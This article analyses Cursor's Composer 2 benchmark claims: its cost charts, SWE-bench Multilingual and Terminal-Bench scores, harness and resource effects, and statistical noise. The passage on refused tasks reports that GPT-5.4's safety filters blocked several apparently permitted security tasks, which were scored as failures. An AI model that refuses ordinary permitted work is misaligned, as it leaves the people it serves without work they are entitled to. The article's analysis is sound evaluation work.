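Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. A model is Pareto-optimal, a term from economics, if no other model on the chart dominates it. These models form the Pareto frontier. Heloir Yan explains the same idea with tokens instead of money, so a higher score on the frontier always requires more tokens.

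Composer 2 beats Opus 4.6 at high effort on both score and cost. Even if the 3.1-point lead isn't real and the two are tied, Composer 2 is still the better choice because it's cheaper. GPT-5.4 at high effort scores higher than Composer 2 but costs more, so the chart alone doesn't show which of those two to buy.

Being Pareto-optimal is a modest achievement on its own, because the cheapest model on a chart qualifies however badly it scores, unless an equally cheap model scores higher. A model can also lose this status quickly. On CursorBench 3.1, Composer 2.5 scores 11 points more than Composer 2 and costs a cent less per task.

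Composer 2's low cost comes mostly from its price per token. Its attempts are about as long as those of other models, according to the technical report. On CursorBench 3.1, GPT-5.5 at medium effort writes fewer tokens per task than Composer 2 but costs four times as much. The chart therefore depends heavily on the price Cursor sets for its own model. Cursor charged 86 per cent less per token for Composer 2 than for Composer 1.5, and another price change could move the model along the cost axis again. Cursor's current leaderboard includes several notes about costs recalculated after other companies changed their prices.

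The meaning of "cost" on the March chart is also unclear. Later leaderboards multiply each model's tokens by its published prices, but the technical report doesn't give the chart's method. Elsewhere, the report compares what Composer costs to serve with what rivals charge. If the chart does the same, its costs include rivals' profit margins but not Cursor's.

List prices are also a poor guide to computation. Composer 2 has the same architecture as Kimi K2.5 and generates 50 per cent more tokens per task on CursorBench 3.1, so it probably needs more computation. Yet Cursor lists it at $0.56 per task and Kimi K2.5 at $0.87.

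Buyers pay prices rather than computing costs. Constellation Research called Composer 2 "10x cheaper than Opus 4.6 and 5x cheaper than GPT-5.4", which is right for the standard version's input tokens. With the default Fast version, the ratios are only 3.3 and 1.7. For Composer 2.5, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $0.07 per task with the standard version and $0.44 with Fast.

Agents also read far more than they write. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found that input makes up about 90 per cent of Cursor's token use. On CursorBench 3.1, the tokens Composer 2 writes would cost under 4 cents per task at the standard rate, out of a total of 56 cents. Much of the rest is probably text the model has already seen, because the harness resends the history at every step. Companies charge a reduced "cache-read" price for these repeated tokens, and Composer 2 has only a small price advantage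 on them. A million cost $0.20 with Composer 2, $0.25 with GPT-5.4 and $0.35 with Composer 2 Fast.

A task with a million repeated tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.30 with Composer 2, $0.65 with Composer 2 Fast and $0.80 with GPT-5.4. The models would use different numbers of tokens in practice, but the example shows how a fivefold difference in advertised price can become a difference of less than a fifth for someone who keeps the default, Composer 2 Fast. Subscribers on individual plans may not notice even that difference, because their plans include a separate allowance for Composer.

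The median can also mislead a buyer, whose monthly bill depends on the average cost per task. If nine tasks cost 30 cents each and a tenth goes badly and costs $5, the median is 30 cents but the average is 77 cents. Cursor's later leaderboards use averages.

Failed tasks also cost money, mostly in engineers' time. On the March scores, GPT-5.4 fails 2.6 fewer tasks in every 100 than Composer 2. At the example's costs, using GPT-5.4 for 100 tasks costs $50 more, or about $19 for each failure avoided. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, GPT-5.4 is the better buy when a failure wastes more than about 12 minutes. Compared with Composer 2 Fast, the threshold is about 3½ minutes.

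## Reading the public benchmark results

Cursor also ran Composer 2 on two public benchmarks, where it scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes) and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). Anyone can run these benchmarks, so many rival models have two scores on the same test, one from Cursor and one from the model's developer. The two scores differ by as much as 12.5 points, and Composer 2's rank can depend on which one a reader uses.

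### Bug reports in nine languages

*SWE-smith* (2025), a paper about producing training tasks for coding agents, introduced SWE-bench Multilingual. The original SWE-bench used only Python projects. The new test has 300 tasks from 42 other GitHub projects, covering JavaScript, TypeScript, C, C++, Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

The method is the same as for SWE-bench. The researcher finds a bug report that the project's developers resolved and a test they added with the fix. The agent gets the bug report and the code from just before the fix. When it finishes, the grader runs the developers' new test, which fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The grader also runs older tests to check that nothing else broke.

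Suppose users of a date library written in Go complain that it rejects 29 February. The developers change one line and add a test that parses "29 February 2024". An agent that fixes the leap-year rule passes, but so does one that only adds a special case for 2024. An agent that fixes the rule but words the error for impossible dates differently may fail if the test also checks that wording. The median task has just one new test, so a single loophole or accident like these can determine whether an agent passes.

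### Eighty-nine jobs in a terminal

Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit that supports computer science research. Nearly 100 developers have contributed to it. Version 2.0 dates from November 2025. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that agents were getting better and that some older tasks were faulty. One task asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube changed its bot defences so often that a solution could work one day and fail the next.

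The new version has 89 tasks, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* sorts into 16 categories. Software engineering is the largest, with 26 tasks. System administration has nine, and security, data science and scientific computing have eight each. Most of the score therefore comes from other kinds of work than ordinary programming, which matters to a buyer who wants an agent for that purpose.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam. The agent gets written instructions and a container, an isolated system with the necessary files and programs already installed. Its time, memory and processing power are limited. In an example from Vals AI, a company that tests models, the agent has to train fastText, a small program for classifying text, on Yelp reviews. When the agent stops, tests check the state of the container rather than the commands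 the agent ran, so any method that produces a good enough classifier passes.

Harbor is the software that starts the containers, installs an agent in each and runs the tests. Cursor calls it the benchmark's "designated harness", which is a little confusing because "harness" can also mean an agent's own prompts and tools, and Harbor can run almost any agent. Composer 2 most likely ran in Cursor's harness, with Harbor managing the containers. Because the agent can vary, each row of the official leaderboard lists both a model and a harness.

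### Two scores for the same model

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives both kinds of figure where they exist.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual: Cursor's figure | SWE-bench Multilingual: maker's figure | Terminal-Bench 2.0: Cursor's figure | Terminal-Bench 2.0: maker's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | | 61.7 | |
| Composer 1.5 | 65.9 | | 47.9 | |
| Composer 1 | 56.9 | | 40.0 | |
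| Claude Opus 4.6 High | 75.8 | 77.8 | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 High | 73.8 | 76.2 | 52.1 (Claude Code) | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | none given | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 74.8 | none given | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | none given | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor ran every model in Cursor's own harness. On Terminal-Bench, it did the same for most models, but for the two Claude models it took the scores of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the official leaderboard. The figures published by the models' makers come from whatever harness each company chose.

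Composer 2 ranks fifth of the ten models on SWE-bench Multilingual by both Cursor's figures and the model makers' figures. On Terminal-Bench, it ranks third by Cursor's figures and fifth by the makers'.

The maker's figure is higher in 10 of the 11 cases where both exist, by about 5 points on average. The exception is GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench. One would expect makers' figures to be higher, because a company can adapt its prompts and tools to its own model and publish the result from the set-up that works best. Composer 2's scores have the same advantage, since Cursor trained and tested the model in its own harness.

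Cursor's SWE-bench figures are the most relevant for a Cursor subscriber choosing a model from the menu, because all the models ran in the software the subscriber will use. Someone choosing between Composer 2 in Cursor and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex will learn more from the model makers' figures. The Claude figures on Terminal-Bench don't help the Cursor subscriber, because they come from Claude Code, which is a different product.

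Cursor's launch announcement and technical report treat the Terminal-Bench scores differently. For every model except Composer 2, the announcement uses the higher of the official leaderboard score and the score from Cursor's own run. The leaderboard scores are from Claude Code for Anthropic's models and from a harness called Simple Codex for OpenAI's. This method favors the other models, because scores vary by chance and the higher of two is more likely to be a lucky one. The technical report gives the score from Cursor's own run even when it's lower. As a result, GPT-5.4 was about 13 points ahead of Composer 2 in VentureBeat's launch story, but only 4.8 points ahead in Cursor's own run.

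### Composer 2 against Opus 4.6

On launch day, SiliconANGLE reported that Composer 2 had beaten Anthropic's model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Composer 2 scored 61.7, which is 3.7 points above the leaderboard score that Cursor used for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (58.0), but 3.7 points below the score that Anthropic published (65.4). The ranking therefore depends on which Opus 4.6 score is used, even before allowing for sampling error.

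According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic produced its own figure with Terminus 2, a basic harness from the Terminal-Bench team, rather than Claude Code. The official leaderboard also had an entry for Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, at 62.9. A copy of the leaderboard, Unbiased AI Bench's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), dates this entry to 6 February, six weeks before Composer 2 came out. Cursor could therefore have used this score, which is 1.2 points higher than Composer 2's.

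For Opus 4.6, Cursor used the Claude Code score, the lowest of the three available. There is a case for this choice, because Anthropic's customers use Claude Code just as Composer 2's users use Cursor. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page follows another reasonable rule and lists each model's best result across harnesses. Under that rule, Composer 2 would have trailed Opus 4.6.

Cursor hasn't published its own Terminal-Bench run of Opus 4.6. But its rule at launch was to use the higher of its own score and the leaderboard's, and Composer 2 still scored higher, so any run of Opus 4.6 in Cursor's infrastructure must have scored below 61.7.

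The prompts probably differed as well. Cursor added instructions to the Terminal-Bench prompts on where to put files and how to set up the environment, while the Claude Code runs on the leaderboard presumably used only the benchmark's own text. The added instructions could affect scores because some tests checked for things that weren't in the original text, but the size of the effect is unknown.

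Buchanan and colleagues found these faults when they audited the benchmark. They used AI agents to go through the tasks, the records of past attempts and the complaints of users, and the maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs. Of the 89 tasks, 28 had something wrong with them:

- In 57 per cent of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In a task about speeding up a database query, for example, the tests required the agent to leave the database file identical down to the last byte, but the instructions didn't say so.
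- In 43 per cent, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29 per cent, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to work reliably.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some tasks had several faults. The maintainers released the repaired tasks in May 2026 as version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions, and the agents' order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). But some agents moved by up to three places, and close comparisons like this one can easily flip.

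Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained more than any other combination in the comparison that Terminal-Bench (2026) published with the new version. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists its score as 58.0 before the repairs and 70.1 after. With the Terminus 2 harness, the same model rose only from 62.9 to 63.8. The repairs therefore reversed which of the two harnesses gave Opus 4.6 the higher score.

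Composer 2 has no published score on version 2.1, the repaired test. It would have to gain 8.4 points to match Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The 14 combinations in Snorkel AI's table gained 4.8 points on average, and only two gained more than 8.4, so Composer 2 would probably score lower than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. It might well match Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, which would require a gain of only 2.1 points.

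On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores below Opus 4.6 whichever Opus figure is used. It is 2.1 points behind the score from Cursor's harness and 4.1 points behind Anthropic's figure. It is almost level with the older Opus 4.5 (73.7 against 73.8), which it beats by 12.9 points on CursorBench. Isolated bug fixes may not reveal the difference between these two models, or CursorBench may suit Cursor's own model.

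### GPT-5.4 and the refused tasks

When Cursor ran Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored all of these as 0. It doesn't name the tasks, but some were probably security tasks. One task in that category is titled "break-filter-js-from-html", which a cautious filter could flag as an attack.

The effect of the refusals is easy to estimate. A score of 66.5 on 89 tasks corresponds to about 59.2 solved tasks in an average pass. If the filters blocked the same five tasks every time, GPT-5.4 solved 59.2 of the remaining 84, which gives

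59.2 ÷ 84 = 70.5 per cent.

The same calculation raises GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 64.8 to 67.1. If Cursor instead means five refused *attempts* over five passes, GPT-5.4's score would rise only to 67.3.

GPT-5.4's 70.5 is not directly comparable to Composer 2's 61.7, because Composer 2's score still includes the five tasks. Composer 2 solved about 54.9 of the 89 tasks, so its score on the other 84 would be 65.4 if it solved none of the five and 59.4 if it solved all of them. GPT-5.4's lead on the tasks that both models could attempt is therefore between 5 and 11 points, compared with 4.8 in the table.

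Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the reader's work. If a model refuses a security team's task, the team has to find another tool. A team that builds online shops may rarely see a refusal, so the 84 tasks are the better guide for that team. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later dropped two tasks because models refused them.

Refusals can't explain the whole gap between Cursor's 66.5 and OpenAI's 75.1, because GPT-5.4 would have reached only 72.1 even if it had solved all five tasks. The harness probably explains much of the rest, since GPT-5.4's scores on this test vary widely between harnesses. The highest score in the table below comes from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), another copy of the leaderboard.

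| Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 (from the Terminal-Bench team) | 55.1 | 62.9 |
| Cursor | 66.5 | not published |
| The maker's own product (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 76.0 | 58.0 |
| ForgeCode (an independent coding agent) | 81.8 | |

Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by almost 8 points in Terminus 2, but GPT-5.4 wins by 18 when each model runs in its maker's product. Composer 2's score of 61.7 falls between theirs both times, above GPT-5.4's in the first comparison and above Opus 4.6's in the second. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness, because a harness that helps one model may hold back another. Comparing the three models in a harness that none of their makers built would require running Composer 2 in Terminus 2.

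Buchanan and colleagues studied why the harness affects GPT-5.4's score so much. On version 2.1, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. When they reran it with up to 32 times the usual time limit, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The models could do most of the same tasks in Terminus 2 but often ran out of time. At the normal limits, more than half of all failed attempts in the study ran out of time.

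A score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 therefore partly measures speed. Composer 2 Fast gets more done before the time runs out than the standard version, so it could score higher. Cursor didn't say in its announcement which version scored 61.7. Speed is useful to a developer waiting for an answer, but it matters less for a job that runs overnight, where an agent that takes twice as long may do just as well.

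### The gain over Kimi K2.5

Cursor's training added 25.3 points to the CursorBench score of the base model, Kimi K2.5. The gains on public benchmarks are smaller, and their size depends on whose Kimi K2.5 score is used as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Gain over Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Gain over Moonshot's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
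| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 bugs, so a gain of 8.6 points means 26 more fixed, and a gain of 0.7 means two more. Cursor's report describes the two models' performance on this test as similar, which fits only the smaller gain. This was candid, since Cursor could have cited the larger gain from its own run.

The small gain suggests that Kimi K2.5 could already fix most of these bugs in a harness that suited it, and that Cursor's training mainly taught it to fix them in Cursor. But the training may have added more than 0.7. If Moonshot used a more helpful prompt than Cursor's very short one, Composer 2 might also have scored higher with that prompt.

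The gain on Terminal-Bench is large by either figure, so better adaptation to Cursor's harness probably doesn't explain all of it. Cursor trained the model on tasks that can require hundreds of actions, which should help with multi-step jobs at a command line. Some of the gain may also come from the model finishing tasks sooner.

The Terminal-Bench scores also affect the estimate of how much Cursor's training added on CursorBench. That estimate was about 17 points if the unfamiliar harness lowered Kimi K2.5's score as much on CursorBench as on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K2.5 scored only 3.5 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's. If the harness lowered its CursorBench score by that amount, the training would account for about 22 of the 25.3 points.

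The comparison with Composer 1.5 is simpler, because Cursor tested both models in its own harness. Composer 2 gained 17.1 points on CursorBench, 13.8 on Terminal-Bench and 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The older model had already solved two thirds of the SWE-bench tasks, which left less room for improvement. Composer 2 cut the failure rate by 31, 26 and 23 per cent respectively, so the gains are closer together by that measure. It is clearly better than its predecessor on both public benchmarks as well as on Cursor's own.

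### Where the two benchmarks stand now

Composer 2's public scores date from March 2026, and both tests have since become less useful for comparing the best models. Terminal-Bench has also changed several times. The table combines the maintainers' release notes with dates from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page and leaderboard scores from the company's pages.

| Terminal-Bench version | Released | Tasks | What changed | Best leaderboard score |
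|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder and better-checked tasks | 84.7 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 87.4 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, more difficult tasks | 42.7 |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired, time limit of 8 hours | 64.8 |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Updated tests | 71.2 |

Composer 2's 61.7 is barely comparable with scores on version 4.0, although it is close to the highest of them, which belongs to Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, scored 78.9 on version 2.1, which is close to the test that Composer 2 took, but only 23.6 on version 4.0. Composer 2 would presumably score lower than that on version 4.0.

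Terminal-Bench's maintainers wrote version 3.0 because the leading models were solving so many of the older tasks that their scores had bunched together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1, and the maintainers report a lead of 12.7 points on version 3.0.

Since version 4.0, the version number has shown which scores remain comparable. A change in the first digit means the maintainers consider the test different enough that every agent has to run again. A change in the second means they only need to regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third leaves all scores valid. Version 2.1 predates this rule and altered instructions and resource limits even though only the second digit changed, so scores from 2.0 and 2.1 don't belong in the same ranking.

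The same model can still have different scores on newer versions of Terminal-Bench. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 at 88.0 according to OpenAI and at about 81 in the harness Anthropic used. On version 4.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is third on the leaderboard with 60.9, but first in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2.

SWE-bench Multilingual still has its original 300 tasks, but fewer companies seem to report it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares eight models but gives a SWE-bench Multilingual score for only two of them. Beam scores 78.3, which is 4.6 points above Composer 2 and slightly above Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Beam ranks sixth of the eight, with 80.1 against 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

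## Telling a real difference from noise

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 3.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6 points less than GPT-5.4. If Cursor collected a new set of similar tasks and ran all three models again, both gaps would change, and one might reverse. How much they would be likely to change depends mostly on the number of tasks. Cursor hasn't published that number, but a reader can still calculate how many tasks would make each gap convincing.

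### Where the variation comes from

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its makers could have chosen. Suppose an agent can fix any bug in web code and none in database code. Its score depends on how many of each the benchmark happens to contain. Running the agent again on the same tasks doesn't remove this dependence, because it will get the same ones right.

Chance also affects each attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses and at two randomness settings. Each combination was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

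A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another by chance, even at temperature zero. That setting is supposed to remove randomness by always choosing the likeliest token, but tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which token that is. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens both times, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt went on to search a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. Repeated runs average out this randomness.

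Graders make errors too. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Luu examined Senior SWE-Bench, where a language model helps decide whether a solution is "tasteful". When Luu had the same model grade the same solutions ten more times, its verdict differed from the official one 23 per cent of the time. Repeated runs average out random changes like these. But when Luu switched to a different grading model, the number of tasteful solutions fell by more than half, and repeating runs with one grader would not reveal such a difference in strictness. Taste is unusually hard to grade, so CursorBench's grader may be much steadier.

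The last source of variation is how much memory, processing power and time the agent gets. Repeating runs under the same limits does not remove this effect.

### The standard error of a score

A simple formula covers the choice of tasks, chance within runs and random grading errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves a fraction p of them, the standard error of its score is

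√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of tasks. About 95 per cent of the time, the two scores are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. For Composer 2's score of 61.3, it would be 4.9 points with 100 tasks and 2.4 points with 400.

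A gap between two agents is less certain than either score, because both scores contain chance. If the agents took separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Two equally good agents would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

Cursor averaged its scores over several passes through the tasks, so the formula gives an upper bound. The quantity p(1 − p) is the sum of two parts: V_task, which comes from some tasks being harder than others, and V_run, which comes from chance within attempts. With K passes, the standard error becomes

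√((V_task + V_run ÷ K) ÷ n).

Running a benchmark several times reduces the standard error only if the agent's results vary between passes. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, five passes cut the standard error from 4.9 points to 2.2. The standard error stays at 4.9 points after five passes if the agent always solves the same 60 tasks.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5 in one harness, which is close to Composer 2's CursorBench score. The formula gives a standard error of 2.15 points for a single run on 500 tasks. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the choice of tasks accounts for √(2.15² − 1.1²) = 1.85 points. Running the same tasks more times would not reduce the uncertainty below 1.85 points.

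Counting repeated attempts at a task as separate tasks is a mistake. Five passes through 100 tasks produce 500 attempts, but these give as much information as 500 separate tasks only if all the tasks are equally hard for the agent.

The upper bound also assumes that the tasks are independent. If many come from one codebase, an agent that handles that codebase well will do well on all of them, so the benchmark provides less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Much of CursorBench probably comes from Cursor's own code, so its scores could predict performance on other companies' code less precisely than the formula implies.

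### How many tasks CursorBench would need

Solving the formula for n gives the number of tasks at which a gap just reaches the 1.96 threshold:

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] ÷ (p_A − p_B)².

For Composer 2 and Composer 1.5, this is 3.84 × (0.237 + 0.247) ÷ 0.171², or about 64.

| Composer 2 compared with | Gap, in points | Tasks needed to reach the threshold | Tasks needed for an 80 per cent chance of reaching it |
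|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | +17.1 | 64 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.1 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | 2,700 | 5,400 |

The last column is for planning a test. If the true gap is 3.1 points and the test has 1,900 tasks, the measured gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula makes this less likely, but roughly doubles the number of tasks needed.

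The gain over Composer 1.5 is almost certainly real. It would be in doubt only if CursorBench had fewer tasks than Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66. To distinguish the other two gaps from noise, CursorBench would need about 2,000 to 3,000 tasks. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading benchmarks for agents often have fewer than 1,000.

Cursor warns below its leaderboard that "small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful". It doesn't say how small, and neither the leaderboard nor the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives error bars. On CursorBench 4.1, the entries in third, fourth and fifth place score 61.5, 61.4 and 61.3. Gaps this small don't show which is better, but the fifth-place entry, Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort, costs $48.11 per task, while the other two each cost less than $9.

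### Comparing agents task by task

These task counts assume that each agent was tested on a separate sample of tasks, but Cursor gave every model the same tasks. This makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and A solves 60 while B solves 50. How confident we can be that the 10-point gap reflects a real difference depends on how many tasks only one of them solves.

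| | A and B struggle with unrelated tasks | A and B struggle with mostly the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve it | 30 | 47 |
| Only A solves it | 30 | 13 |
| Only B solves it | 20 | 3 |
| Neither solves it | 20 | 37 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.0 points | 3.9 points |

If a is the number of tasks only A solves and b the number only B solves, the standard error of the gap is

√([(a + b) ÷ n − ((a − b) ÷ n)²] ÷ n).

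In the first column, the gap is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. In the second, it is 2.6, which is fairly convincing, although each agent's score is the same in both columns.

Luu gives counts for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks that each model attempted four times. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34. If the models were equally good, each should win about 39.5 of the 79 tasks that weren't ties, with a standard deviation of 4.4. GPT-5.5's 57 wins are almost four standard deviations above that. The overall scores of 67 and 54 are much weaker evidence, because the gap between them is barely two standard errors under the formula for separate samples.

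Luu still considers the result worthless for choosing a model because hardly any of the tasks resemble the work Luu uses agents for. A real difference in benchmark scores can be irrelevant to a buyer who needs a model for other kinds of tasks.

Outsiders who lack results for each task can use a rule of thumb. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models tested on the same tasks is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This halves the number of tasks needed, so CursorBench would need about 950 to support Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6 and about 1,350 to support its deficit to GPT-5.4.

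Repeated passes can reduce these numbers further. Once the shared difficulty of the tasks has cancelled out, most of the remaining noise usually comes from chance within runs, which averaging removes. Wang estimates that a gap on HumanEval, an older test with 164 short programming tasks, must be 11 points to count as significant if the models are run once on separate samples of tasks, but only 2 to 4 points if they share tasks and their runs are averaged.

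A few hundred tasks could therefore be enough for CursorBench to show that a 3-point lead is real, if Cursor ran enough passes. Cursor has the data to check this and could publish a standard error for the difference in score between each pair of models. Until it does, the sensible reading is that Composer 2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are roughly level on this test.

### Applying the formulas to the public tests

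The public benchmarks are easier to judge because we know how many tasks they have. The standard error of Composer 2's score is at most about 5 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.5 points on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. The table uses Cursor's figures for every model, and the last column uses Wang's rule of thumb.

| Benchmark | Composer 2 compared with | Gap, in points | Standard error, separate samples | Standard error, shared tasks |
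|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Composer 1.5 | +13.8 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −4.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 1.5 | +7.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −3.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Only the gains over Composer 1.5 exceed twice the standard error for shared tasks. By the stricter formula for separate samples, even the 13.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench is just under twice the standard error. But Composer 2 beat Composer 1.5 on all three tests, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gaps to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are all small enough to be due to chance by either formula.

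Terminal-Bench leaderboards do print error bars, but these are much narrower. On version 2.1, Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8 with a margin of 2.3 points, while the formula gives a standard error of 3.9. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's developers for counting only the chance variation from repeating the same 89 tasks, which would explain the difference. Such an error bar is enough for someone who cares only about those tasks, but a buyer wants to know how the agent will do on other work.

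### How much memory and time limits matter

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which describes an experiment on how the machine running a benchmark affects the scores. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded its allowance, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

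The engineers then ran one Claude model on the whole benchmark under six settings, ranging from the exact recommended limits to no limits, with the same harness and tasks. The model scored 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest ones, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but the score barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the model must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing many Python packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have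 written any code. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory for 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models also scored higher with more resources, by varying amounts, but Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

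Anthropic advises readers to doubt any gap below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the machines. The machines were probably matched on CursorBench, since Cursor ran its agents on its own Anyrun platform. Even then, equal resource limits can favour a model that happens to use fewer resources. On Terminal-Bench, the machines probably differed, because Composer 2 ran in Cursor's infrastructure and Opus 4.6's score came from the leaderboard. Memory limits alone could explain a gap of 3.7 points.

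The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. They haven't measured this, but spreading the passes over several days would average out any such effect.

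### Deciding whether to believe a gap

A reader with nothing but two published scores can get quite far with these steps:

1. Check that both scores come from the same version of the test, and look up the harness and effort level. If these differ, the gap may be real but have little to do with the models.
2. Find the number of tasks, ignoring repeated attempts. If it is unpublished, divide 19,000 by the square of the gap in points. The result is roughly how many tasks the gap needs if both scores are between 30 and 70. Half as many will usually do if both agents took the same tasks.
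3. If the number of tasks is known, divide 50 by its square root to get a cautious standard error for a gap on shared tasks. With 100 tasks, that is 5 points. Treat a gap smaller than one standard error as a tie and a gap larger than two as probably real. Anything in between is weak evidence.
4. Unless the testers matched the machines, doubt a gap of less than 3 points even if the test has thousands of tasks.
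5. If the gap is still unclear and the decision is expensive, ask the publisher for results by task, or run both agents several times on a sample of your own work.

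## Checking whether the test favours its maker

A company that writes a test, runs it and enters its own model can gain an advantage without dishonesty, and nothing Cursor has published suggests that it cheated on CursorBench. Composer 2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3.1 points, so even a slight advantage could explain the lead. Such an advantage could arise in four main ways.

| Route | How it raises the maker's score | What would reveal it |
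|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | The model's training data contain the test's tasks, answers or source code | Searching the training data, or asking the model to recite answers it should never have seen |
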